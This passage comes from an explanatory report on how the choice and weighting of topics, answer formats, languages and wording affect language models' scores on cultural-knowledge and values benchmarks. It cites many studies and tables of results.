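In the more diverse countries, asking only about religion would have shown complete agreement with the human consensus, while asking only about political culture would have shown 24% agreement. The average over all twelve subjects is about 50%.

Some of this gap comes from the differing lengths of the survey's answer scales. Only exact matches count, and they are harder to get on a longer scale. Suppose the models' average is always off by a tenth of the scale. On a four-point scale that is 0.3 points, and the rounded answers would still match about 70% of the time. On a ten-point scale it is 0.9 points, and they would match only about 10% of the time. Many of the questions about political culture use a ten-point scale, while some of the religious questions,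 such as whether the respondent believes in heaven, only allow yes or no.

Corruption and well-being make a fairer comparison, because each has five questions with four possible answers. Across the ten countries, the models matched the human consensus on 42 of 50 answers about corruption and 20 of 50 about well-being. The number of possible answers can't explain that difference. But five questions are a small sample of a subject, and the well-being questions ask how often a family has gone without things such as food, medicine or a safe home. People's answers to those questions may vary too much within a country for there to be a real consensus.

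Consensus methods can produce an answer even when people don't agree on one. If half of a country answers 1 and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5, which nobody chose. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, an anthropological study that used the same software, counted a view as shared only if the main pattern of agreement was at least three times as strong as the next one. Pothugunta and Lalor also treat a weak main pattern as a sign of no consensus. This matters most for divisive subjects such as politics.

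The subject also affected which models came closest to people's answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 72B did well on economic values, ethical values and security, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was closest to the consensus on corruption and religion. A researcher choosing a model by its answers on religion could easily pick a different one than if they had asked about economic values.

The results differ less clearly between the two groups of countries. The models matched people on 77% of the security questions in the more diverse countries and 37% in the less diverse ones, but even this gap could be due to chance, because each group had only five countries and there were twelve subjects to compare. After Pothugunta and Lalor corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference in match rate between the groups was significant.

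The alignment study *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its whole analysis on a single question rather than a whole subject. It uses the World Values Survey question about the importance of God, in three countries, because answers differ so much between cultures. The paper acknowledges that its findings may not hold for politics, gender or economics, and the table above is a good reason to take that limitation seriously.

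Some findings hold across subjects. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested whether six models knew how public opinion had changed between two periods. Every model, in every subject and region, was less accurate about both periods when opinion had shifted strongly than when it had been stable. A test of fewer subjects would have led to the same conclusion. But that conclusion is only about which kind of question is harder, and it can hold in every subject even if scores vary a lot between them.

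### Improvements on one subject

Developers also use cultural tests to check whether a change to a model has helped. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gives a factual example. Further training on Arabic proverbs and poetry had no overall effect on how well models answered cultural questions. On food, however, there were 18 improvements and 3 setbacks, while in the "Other" category there were 66 and 65. With a food test alone, the training would have looked like a success. (The counts combine several models and training sets, so one question can appear more than once, and 18 to 3 is weaker evidence than it looks.)

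*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports better results from narrow training. Food examples from a single Arab country improved models' results across Arab countries, and examples from Syria and the United Arab Emirates produced the largest average gains, almost 7%. With one training method, Google's Gemma 2 gained an average of 27.67% on multiple-choice questions. A gain that large from a few food examples probably comes more from learning how to answer the questions than from learning about Arab culture.

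A broad average can hide effects too. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to shift models' values by altering their internal activity as they answer. One experiment was meant to make models favour self-expression over survival, one of the two contrasts on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Qwen moved 0.15 in the intended direction in workplace scenarios and 0.22 in the opposite direction in legal ones. Its average over all the scenarios hardly changed, so that figure alone would suggest the method did nothing. Llama was more consistent across subjects.

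### Comparisons between countries and languages

A model may be more accurate about one country than another on some subjects but not on others. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested models' factual knowledge of nine countries, including leaders' birth years and the locations of monuments. GPT-4 did about as well on monument questions in Japanese and Hindi as in Western languages. Nearly all the models' results on national parks and wars, however, varied widely between countries and between languages. A test of monuments alone would have made GPT-4's knowledge look more even than it was.

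For GPT-4o mini in CultureSynth, the result on a single subject usually matched the overall ranking of two languages when their averages were far apart, but not when they were close. Zhang and colleagues report the model's net win rate against a baseline model on 12 subjects in each language. The rate averaged about 22 in French, 1 in Chinese and −5 in Arabic. French was ahead of Arabic on 11 of the 12 subjects and ahead of Chinese on 11. Chinese was ahead of Arabic on six, behind on five and level on one.

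Almost any subject would have shown that GPT-4o mini did better against the baseline in French, but a single subject would have been about as likely to put Arabic ahead of Chinese as behind it. Each rate can vary by about 14 points by chance, so many of the reversals between Arabic and Chinese may not be real. The rates also depend on how good the baseline is in each language, so they don't directly measure how much the model knows.

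Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a result extends to other subjects. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured the political opinions that 11 models expressed in 16 languages. On public transport, all 11 models showed a gap in the same direction between two of the languages. On other topics, that gap narrowed or reversed. Testing more models on public transport alone could therefore have made a researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion that the gap held across topics.

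The most detailed figures on agreement between models come from *CultureForest*, which measures something closer to competence than factual recall. For each category, the researchers ranked the 53 countries and regions by each model's score, correlated the rankings for every pair of models and averaged the correlations. The table gives these averages for two formats. In the first, the model judges four described behaviours separately and must get all four right. In the second, it writes its own answer, and a small verifier model checks it against three norms.

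| Category | Questions | Questions per country | Agreement, judging | Agreement, writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etiquette | 1,262 | 23.8 | 0.705 | 0.898 |
| Important dates | 1,223 | 23.1 | 0.567 | 0.830 |
| Business | 959 | 18.1 | 0.620 | 0.896 |
| Communication | 685 | 12.9 | 0.622 | 0.873 |
| Greetings | 640 | 12.1 | 0.606 | 0.812 |
| Naming | 412 | 7.8 | 0.643 | 0.831 |
| Religion | 131 | 2.5 | 0.529 | 0.888 |
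| Family | 66 | 1.2 | 0.332 | 0.957 |

In the judging format, models agree fairly well on which countries' etiquette questions are hard, but much less on which countries' family questions are. The paper's explanation is that family, religion and important dates depend more heavily on the particular culture. For family and religion, a simpler explanation is that there are few questions. With about one family question per country, a single mistake can move a country from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom. Too few questions can't explain the fairly low agreement on important dates, which have about 23 per country.

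In the writing format, family instead has the highest agreement of all, but neither 0.332 nor 0.957 is good evidence about family life. With only one question per country, ranking the countries amounts to ranking individual questions, and the same questions may be hard for different models. The scoring could also increase agreement, because norms that people may sometimes break count half as much as strict ones. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores separately for each country, a country whose only family question involved three strict norms would tend to get a more extreme score from every model.

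Even the more dependable figures come from comparing different models on the same subject. If two models both do badly on Greek etiquette, that doesn't show whether either does badly on Greek religion. Finding out would require comparing a single model's ranking of the countries on etiquette with its ranking of them on other subjects. The six larger categories probably have enough questions to make this worthwhile.

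### When countries have different mixes of topics

An uneven mix of topics can distort a comparison between countries even if a model knows both equally well. Take the 38.9% share of food in the Italian questions that Chiu and colleagues collected by letting contributors choose their own subjects. Suppose that a model gets 80% of food questions and 60% of all other questions right in every country. Its score for Italy would be

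$$0.389 \times 80 + 0.611 \times 60 = 67.8\%.$$

For a country with 10% food questions, overall accuracy would be 62.0%. Italy's 5.8-point lead comes entirely from the mix of topics and doesn't show that the model knows Italy better. With two topics, this distortion equals the difference in topic share multiplied by the difference in accuracy, here 0.289 × 20 points.

The mix of subjects can also put the countries in the wrong order. Suppose the model scores 3 points higher on the second country than on Italy in both categories, with 83% on food and 63% on the rest. Its overall score for the second country is then 65.0%, still below Italy's 67.8%.

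Standardising to a common mix of topics fixes this. The researcher calculates the accuracy on each topic for each country, then applies one set of topic weights to every country. If food counts for 20% everywhere, the model in the first example scores 64% on both countries. Similarly, demographers compare death rates in a young country and an old one by calculating what the rates would be if both had the same age structure.

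As with comparisons between models, changing the mix of topics can reverse the order of two countries only if each scores higher than the other on some topic. If a model scores 80% on food and 60% on everything else for one country, and 70% and 65% for another, the first country has the higher overall score only if food counts for more than a third of it.

Standardising also makes scores less precise if it gives a lot of weight to topics with few questions. In the first example, which uses CulturalBench's 36 questions about Italy, the standard error of the Italian score is about 7.6 points before standardising, which is already larger than the distortion from the topic mix. Reducing the weight of food to 10% raises the standard error to about 9.5 points, because the score then depends mostly on the 22 questions about other subjects. For a test this small, collecting more questions is at least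 as important as adjusting the mix, though the mix would be the larger problem in a test with thousands of questions per country. If a country has no questions on a topic, the researcher has to drop that topic for every country or guess the missing score.

The most serious difficulty is that a topic with the same name may cover different things in different cultures. A question about keeping meat and dairy apart in an Israeli kitchen could go under food or religion, while few Italian questions would be as hard to classify for that reason. Using the same mix of topics for every country also gives religion the same weight where it affects meals, shop hours and public transport as where it affects few people's daily lives. That may suit a comparison of how much a model knows about religion in each country, but it represents either culture less accurately.

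Psychologists face a similar problem when they give the same questionnaire in several countries. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains measurement invariance, the condition that people with the same level of a trait should have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. On a cultural test, a model that knows equally much about family life in Italy and Japan should, on average, score the same on both countries' family questions. If the Japanese questions cover more obscure customs, giving family the same weight in both countries doesn't make the scores comparable.

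Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this condition. Didenko and colleagues describe the dispute over the index of emancipative values, which is based on the World Values Survey. One analysis of human answers found that only the part of the index about personal choice was comparable across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, considers strict invariance too demanding, while other researchers argue that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. The survey at least asks people in different countries the same questions, whereas CulturalBench asks different questions about each country. Standardising CulturalBench's topics can therefore correct for differences between countries in how many questions are about food, but not in how hard those questions are.

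## How does the choice of topics compare with wording, language and answer format?

The choice of topics is a large source of error, but often not the largest. Changing the answer format or the language of the question can change a model's score more than changing the topic. Small changes in wording seem to matter less on factual questions than on questions about values. Some faults, such as an undefined answer option, affect every topic alike, so adding topics does not fix them.

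The fairest comparisons change one thing at a time within a single test. In BLEnD-Vis, accuracy differed by 23 points between the easiest and hardest topics. Rewording the questions changed the average across the six topics by less than 2 points, and switching to the picture format changed it by about 17. For values, Didenko and colleagues found that the model's role mattered at least as much as the theme, while translation into Russian and temperature affected the scores much less.

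### Choosing an answer and judging every option

Chiu and colleagues tested models on the same 1,696 factual questions in two formats. In the easy format, the model picks one of four options. In the hard format, the model is given each option separately, labels it true or false as an answer to the question, and gets credit only if all four labels are right. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, scored 89.6% in the easy format and 61.4% in the hard one. The topics were the same in both formats, so they can't explain the difference.

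Some of the drop comes from the scoring. The hard format requires four correct judgements per question, so blind guessing scores 6.25%, compared with 25% in the easy format, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If o1's errors were independent, a hard score of 61.4% would mean it got 88.5% of the individual judgements right, and that rate is close to its multiple-choice score. The hard score therefore doesn't show that o1 didn't know two in five of the customs.

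People scored 92.4% in both formats, which suggests that changing the format need not lower a well-informed respondent's score much. But the comparison favors people, because the test keeps only questions on which the human checkers agreed, and the checkers saw all four options together.

A shortcut can also raise scores on the easy format. Chiu and colleagues converted each option and the country's name into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with related meanings close together, and chose the option closest to the country's name, as chopsticks might be to China. This scored 40.4% without using the question. A model that scores 40% may therefore know which things go with which countries but nothing about the customs. The shortcut can't account for a score near 90%, but it makes weak models look better informed than they are.

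Models also had trouble with customs that allow more than one answer. In the hard format, they averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct option and 20.9% on the 142 with several, while people's scores differed by only 6.1 points. A topic with many such customs would look hard even if the models knew its most common practices well.

These results date from around the beginning of 2025. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Cultural Reasoning on CulturalBench-Hard (CB-H) (test)* has scores from 2026, but they are all for fairly small open models, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models would score. The highest of them is 46.98%, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

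*CultureForest* has results for more recent models at three levels of difficulty:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% | 25.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1% |

The older Llama model scores 4 points higher than GPT-5.2 at the easy level but 22 points lower at the medium level. Covering more topics at the easy level would probably not have revealed the medium-level gap, because all five models already score near the top of the scale there.

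Test writers can make guessing harder without giving up automatic marking. *MyCulture* (2025), a test about Malaysia, describes a format in which the model must pick the full set of correct options from a list. If four of eight options are correct, a blind guess has a 1 in 70 chance of success. However, a model that finds three of the four gets the same mark as one that finds none.

### Writing an answer, and writing it in another language

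Scores can fall sharply when models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. When given ten options, each filling the same role in a different culture's version of a story, the models chose correctly 67% of the time. Without options, they answered correctly 26% of the time. Random guessing among ten options would be right only about 10% of the time, so luck explains little of the gap.

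The study also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from a model's internal activity. The probe was right 79% of the time. A model can evidently hold information that it fails to write down, although the probe's own training may help it find associations that the model couldn't use. A low score on free answers is therefore good evidence about what users will get, but weaker evidence about what the model has learned.

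Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found an even larger gap. They wrote 296 questions about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, on six subjects that include kinship, burial and proverbs. GPT-4o mini got 87.0% on multiple choice, but only 2.3% of its free answers were fully correct. The free-answer task was more demanding, because it required explaining the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences, and it covered only 59 of the questions. Even so, the free-answer score could not have been predicted from the multiple-choice score.

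Language made just as much difference for some models. On multiple choice, Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% in English and 46.1% in Igbo, and AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for African languages, scored 99.5% and 74.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 1.1 points lower in Igbo. Testing only in English would have missed the 28-point gap between the first two models in Igbo.

This differs greatly from the small effect of the Russian translation in GYROval. That may be partly because GYROval measured values, but it probably has more to do with models learning from far more text in Russian than in Igbo. The effect of testing in one language therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

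In the free answers, switching to Igbo mainly harmed the quality of the language and its suitability for the situation. For most models, it did not significantly lower the marks for factual accuracy or cultural detail, but those marks were already very low in English and had little room to fall.

### Wording and response scales in tests of values

Questions about values have no correct answer, so a model's replies can depend heavily on how the questions are presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied the format in two ways that don't change what a question means. They reversed the response scale, so that it ran from "not at all important" to "very important" instead of the other way round, and they varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option.

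The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on these four-point scales is 0.33, so a model would move about that far by shifting one step in the same direction on a third of the questions. A researcher using only one version could easily mistake an effect of option order for a model's cultural leaning.

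The shifts remained after averaging over 180 questions, which would have cancelled most of them out if they had gone in random directions. Asking every question with the scale in both orders protects against a tendency to prefer one end, but covering more subjects does not, because the tendency affects questions about religion and questions about work alike.

Khan and colleagues also studied preferences that models don't state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and models then rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating produced an effect of 0.770 on long-term orientation but only 0.015 on power distance. In this case, the effect of the format depended heavily on the topic, so a test limited to power distance would have found almost no effect from asking for reasons.

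Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference. Earlier researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included one. The ranking of countries therefore depended on forcing a choice, though GPT-4o may still have a leaning, since models may learn to give neutral answers to sensitive questions.

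The values a model expresses in two answer formats can be almost unrelated. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a values test for open models, which compared each model's questionnaire answers with how it completed short situations. Across 14 models, the median rank correlation between the two value profiles was 0.04. Whatever subjects it covered, the questionnaire would have been nearly useless for predicting how a given model handled the situations.

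Rewording seems to affect factual tests less, at least in how they rank models. Didenko and colleagues also describe PromptEval, which used 100 prompt templates for the academic test MMLU. Within a subject, the best and worst templates gave scores about 10 points apart on average, but the order of the models, averaged over subjects, stayed largely the same. MMLU isn't a cultural test, but this pattern fits the small effect of rewording in BLEnD-Vis.

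Unstable answers also limit what a comparison with people can show. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in four languages to imagine surveying ten people on a subject and report their replies. The language was the only hint of the culture. The models' opinions were less consistent across prompts than human opinions were across repeated survey samples, where correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The gap may be partly due to the method, because the human figures come from resampling people, not from rewording questions. Still, more consistent models also matched human opinion better, and consistency predicted this match better than skill in the language did.

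### What open prompts bring out

An open prompt has no answer options and often no single right answer. A researcher might ask for a short text about a person from Spain having dinner, then look at which dishes appear. This is closer to ordinary use than multiple choice, and it can reveal things no test writer thought of. But it mostly shows what the model outputs first, which is only a small part of its knowledge.

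A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one with some randomness. Repeating a prompt draws from the same probabilities, so the most likely answer keeps coming back. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 replies to each prompt on six topics, including food, clothing and books. Given an English prompt about books and the United States, one model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of the 500 replies. It had almost certainly learned about other American novels, but nothing in the prompt made it likely to mention them.

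The usual sampling settings can completely hide a model's alternative answers. For the models they ran themselves, Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words likelier, and then kept only the most likely words that together had 90% of the probability. Suppose one novel has a probability of 85% and another has 15%. The temperature changes the split to about 92% and 8%, and the 90% rule then removes the second novel, so it would never appear, no matter how many replies were collected.

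Models give different answers when the prompt language changes. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the number of things named in both languages divided by the number named in either. The models' average overlap ranged from 0.11 to 0.21. At 0.2, two lists of 30 dishes about the same country would share 10. Prompts in a country's own language produced slightly more variety on average, 26.5 different things against 23.6, but there were many exceptions.

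Besides variety, Zhao and colleagues measured how many of the named things came from the right country, because a model could name 40 dishes and put half of them in the wrong one. Mentioning the country in English usually improved this accuracy most.

Bhatt and Diaz (2024) covered a much wider range of subjects in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*. They asked six models, now several generations old, to explain 345 topics to people of 193 nationalities and to write children's stories on 35 other topics. The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated replies for the same nationality. In the stories, for example, an American boy finds an apple and an Indian boy plays near a mango tree.

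Much of this breadth probably added little to the study of culture. Bhatt and Diaz covered physics and mathematics as well as politics and religion, and they suggest that an explanation of elections has more reason to vary by country than an explanation of inertia. They also measured adaptation by counting changed words, so replacing Tommy with Raj counts as adaptation even if the story stays the same. Similarity between countries' values in surveys correlated only weakly with similarity between their texts.

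Dividing a culture into narrow subjects is a better way to get past a model's first answer. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write if–then statements about 65 subtopics of daily life in five countries. Over three rounds, the model then broke some statements into smaller steps and continued others. For example, it could follow a chain of actions at breakfast in Indonesia. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the countries' other languages.

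Two native speakers per country judged samples of these statements. The table shows the share they considered specific to the country and the share they considered correct.

| Country | Specific, English | Specific, local language | Correct, English | Correct, local language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 80.8% | 59.1% | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Egypt | 56.9% | 13.4% | 89.2% | 82.8% |
| Japan | 72.7% | 55.9% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
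| Indonesia | 40.0% | 42.1% | 81.0% | 70.7% |

The Arabic statements about Egypt were mostly correct, but few of them were specifically about Egypt. Checking only for errors would have missed this difference between the languages. The ratings also cover only what GPT-4o wrote, so they can't reveal customs it left out, and the list of subtopics still determines which subjects it wrote about.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, studied which country a model chooses when a question doesn't name one, not whether its answer about that country is correct. They wrote 20 questions, such as which values shape family life, on each of 66 subtopics, translated them into 23 other languages, and told eight models to choose the place themselves.

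The prompt language made a large difference. In Assamese, 83% of the answers were about a country where the language is official, compared with 31% in English, even though English is official in many countries. The remaining answers were most often about Japan or the United States. This ranking also varied by topic, with Japan dropping to third or fourth place on politics and history and South Korea rising to third on media. The figures by topic leave out answers about the language's own countries, so they can't show whether language or topic has more influence. But testing only in English, even across all 66 subtopics, would not have shown how differently the models answer in Assamese.

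### When the answer key measures something else

NormAd-ETI tests etiquette with 2,615 short stories from 75 countries. The model classifies a character's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The prompt includes a specific rule of etiquette, a country with a general value, or only the name of a country. Accuracy falls as the prompt gives less information, which may be evidence that models lack knowledge of local customs.

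Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined how the test's designers made the "neither" stories. The designers had paired each one with a rule from a different cultural region, so "neither" meant that the rule didn't apply. The prompt never includes this definition, and when it gives only a country, it also omits the rule that the answer depends on.

In one story, Maria greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The story is paired with a rule about wearing neat clothes, but a model in the country-only condition is told the country, Peru, and not the rule. "Acceptable" would be a sensible answer, but it is wrong according to the answer key.

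The seven models in the audit, which include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly identified 47% of the "neither" stories when they were given the rule and 5% when they were given only the country. Gemini identified none of them in the country version and scored 65.3% overall, but it judged about 94% of the other stories correctly. Most of its apparent ignorance of etiquette is therefore a failure to guess what "neither" meant.

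Singh and colleagues then asked separately whether the norms applied and whether the behaviour was acceptable. They scored both with Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. When models were given only the country instead of the rule, the average fell from 0.63 to 0.05 on the first question and from 0.88 to 0.53 on the second. The fall on the second question suggests that models do lack some knowledge of local customs. The original score mixes this lack of knowledge with the other problem.

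The results by topic show how little a different choice of subjects would have helped. These scores give the three possible answers equal weight.

| Topic | Rule shown | Country and value shown | Only country shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic etiquette | 79.3% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Eating | 78.5% | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| Visiting | 76.0% | 61.2% | 53.8% |
| Gifts | 73.9% | 54.1% | 47.2% |

Scores differ by at most about 7 points between topics, but fall by 22 to 27 points in every topic when the rule is removed. All four topics belong to etiquette, so a wider range might have produced larger differences, though it would still have had the same faulty label. Explaining in the prompt that "neither" means the rule doesn't apply helped the models identify a further 33% of these stories when the prompt included the rule, but only 12% when it gave just the country.

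A topic can also contain questions that make no sense for the people they are about. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Food and holidays both belong in a test of everyday life, so someone checking only the topic list would not notice the problem.

### Which errors shrink as topics are added

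Adding topics averages out a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular subjects. If a change of format raises scores on some topics and lowers them on others, those shifts also partly cancel. The format's average effect remains, and adding topics makes the estimate of it more precise but does not reduce it.

The generalizability coefficient can include this. With $k$ topics and $n$ items on each, as before, and the items evenly spread over $f$ formats, it becomes

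$$G = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{topic}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{format}}}{f} + \dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{kn}}.$$

The format term does not depend on $k$, so a model that does unusually well on multiple choice keeps that advantage however many subjects the questions cover.

If the format interaction has a variance of 0.0010 in the invented 600-item test with the larger topic interaction, a model's score in one format will typically differ by about 3 points from what its general ability and the format's difficulty would predict.

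| Topics | $G$ with one format | $G$ with two formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Going from one topic to 12 improves the coefficient more than any other available change. After that, a second answer format adds 0.07, while another 18 topics add 0.01. Repeating the same questions usually adds even less. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation for another test in which asking the questions 20 times instead of once raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

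Mixing formats makes sense only if a good result in any of them would count equally. Someone choosing a model to write advice for travellers should test written answers in the languages the travellers use, because an average that includes multiple choice would partly measure a task the model will never do. The coefficient $G$ is also calculated as if the answer key were correct. If "neither" is undefined in every topic, all 30 topics will produce the same wrong ranking, and $G$ will indicate that the ranking is reliable.

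## Which topics should count, and how much should each weigh?

Every overall score weights its topics, even if nobody chose the weights. A test that reports the percentage of correct answers weights each topic by its number of questions. Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right about a country's cuisine, 60% about its architecture and 50% about its customs, while model B gets 70%, 68% and 60%. These scores are invented, but the last set of weights below comes from a survey in France.

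| Weights for cuisine, architecture and customs | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly food: 70%, 15%, 15% | 79.5% | 68.2% |
| Equal: a third each | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| French survey: 24%, 59%, 17% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

In the survey, architecture had a share of 35.69%, cuisine 14.31% and customs 10%. These add up to 60%, so dividing each by 0.6 gives weights that total 100%. With these weights, model A scores 14 points lower than on the food-heavy test and falls behind model B, even though both models' answers are the same as before.

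French weights count architecture much more heavily than equal weights do, but model A's score barely changes because its 60% on architecture is fairly close to its average.

There are four common ways to set the weights, and each supports a different claim.

| Weights based on | What the score estimates |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares | Average accuracy over the listed topics |
| Item counts | The share of questions like those in this test that the model gets right |
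| What local people call important | How well the model knows the things they named |
| What users ask | How often a user's question gets a correct answer |

### Equal weights and item counts

Equal weights are easy to explain and prevent the largest topic from dominating. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) used 30 questions from each of five categories to test models on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. It scored written answers, which is closer to testing competence than factual recall. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 6.50 out of 10 on everyday common sense about Japan but 2.33 on proverbs, slang and other language questions. Its average over the five categories was 5.09, and a test with fewer language questions would have given it a higher average.

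Even if every topic has equal weight, the result depends on how the test writer divides up the subject. Manners would count for about 24% of the score on CulturalBench, which splits them into four topics, and about 6% on CulturALL, which mostly puts them in one.

The number of questions on each topic depends on which questions are easy to collect. When Guo and colleagues gathered cultural questions from six existing collections, they found few about social norms or everyday common sense, so they asked native speakers to write 646 more. Without those additions, a score that weighted every question equally would mostly have reflected other subjects.

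A single contributor can also distort the counts. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) traces 117 of the 4,326 questions (2.7%) in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of general factual knowledge, to one person. Each of the 117 asks for the founding date of a Colombian municipality.

They also make the test seem to cover the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) better than it does. Questions about these countries make up 8.4% of the test, but only 5.4% without Colombia. Counting countries or regions would not show that so many of the questions are about the same kind of fact.

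The founding dates can change a model's overall score by at most 2.7 points, but they could badly distort a separate score for the Global South. On that score, a model that got half of the other 245 questions right would get 34% if it knew none of the founding dates and 66% if it knew them all. Zahra and colleagues also rated the questions for cultural bias. Their two raters agreed poorly on some parts of the scale, but this doesn't affect the count of founding dates.

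### What people ask about

For a model that will answer questions about a culture, the natural weight for each topic is its share of users' questions. Good data on these shares are hard to find. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of conversations with language models, 9.0% of conversations are about travel, 8.4% food, 7.7% education, 6.2% relationships and 0.3% politics and elections. But these are shares of all conversations, and some may not involve culture, such as a travel question about the price of a flight.

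Cultural questions can be a small share of the total. Guo and colleagues looked for them in Aya, a collection of questions and answers that native speakers wrote for training models. They kept 27% of the Chinese questions, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. The contributors were writing training examples, so these shares may not match what people ask in practice.

Raw usage data also give more weight to people who use chatbots heavily. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that requests to fix programming errors dominated *WildChat*, a public collection of real conversations. The researchers removed these requests because a small group of users had sent so many.

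English speakers are overrepresented too. Zahra and colleagues found that 76.3% of a sample of 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, were in English, while an estimated 25.9% of internet users are English speakers. Only one conversation was in Arabic, one in Hindi and one in Indonesian, so weights based on this sample would barely reflect what Indonesians ask.

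*CaLMQA* (2024) comes closer to data on real cultural queries. It contains culturally specific questions from community websites in languages other than English. The researchers looked for sites with at least 500 suitable answered questions on a wide range of topics, and rejected some sites where too few of the questions were suitable. These rules are sensible for building a test, but they affect the mix of topics, so CaLMQA is a better source of questions than of topic weights. For example, a forum devoted to weddings would not qualify, however many people used it.

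Language models can't reliably guess which topics people ask about. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* counted questions on 16 topics from 18 countries on Yahoo! Answers, a former question-and-answer website, and had six models rank the same topics from each country's point of view. The average correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for Llama 3 8B to −0.29 for GPT-4o. The models ranked family and relationships near the top, while people tended to ask about subjects such as arts, beauty and business.

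Even a perfect count of those questions would show what people in a country ask, which may differ from what people ask about that country. Residents of Italy seldom need to ask when Italians eat dinner, but visitors might. A test for a travel assistant would therefore need different topic weights from a test for a model that serves Italians.

### What local people say matters

Asking people what matters in their own culture avoids leaving the choice of topics to researchers or heavy users. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries, and the answers depended heavily on the question. Asked what "culture" means, people mentioned language, traditions, beliefs and art. When they chose three important aspects of identity from a list of 19, 48% chose religion or tradition and 39% chose family. Many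 people named landmarks and food when asked which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" mattered most.

Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, used the third question to estimate topic weights for nine of the countries. Their study is about emphasis, so it measures neither factual knowledge nor agreement with people's values. It had five steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted people's free-text answers into 11 facets of culture, plus "Other".
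2. The share of labels for each facet in a country became that facet's weight.
3. The researchers put 85 prompt templates to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran each template five times, which gave 425 replies per country from each model.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed all the facets that appeared in each reply.
5. The researchers calculated each facet's share of these mentions and compared it with the survey weight.

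| Facet | Average weight | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2% | Brazil, 31.7% | Japan, 55.6% |
| Social practices and customs | 14.2% | Italy, 6.6% | Indonesia, 21.3% |
| Cuisine | 7.2% | India, 1.4% | France, 14.3% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7% | Mexico, 2.0% | Brazil, 11.6% |
| Communication | 6.2% | India, 0.6% | South Korea, 13.7% |
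| Performance and art | 5.9% | Japan, 2.2% | Italy, 12.1% |
| Important figures | 3.4% | India, 1.2% | South Korea, 6.7% |
| Religious rituals | 3.4% | South Korea, 0.8% | India, 9.9% |
| Events | 2.9% | South Korea, 0.2% | Brazil, 7.5% |
| Fashion and style | 1.5% | Brazil, 0% | Indonesia, 6.2% |
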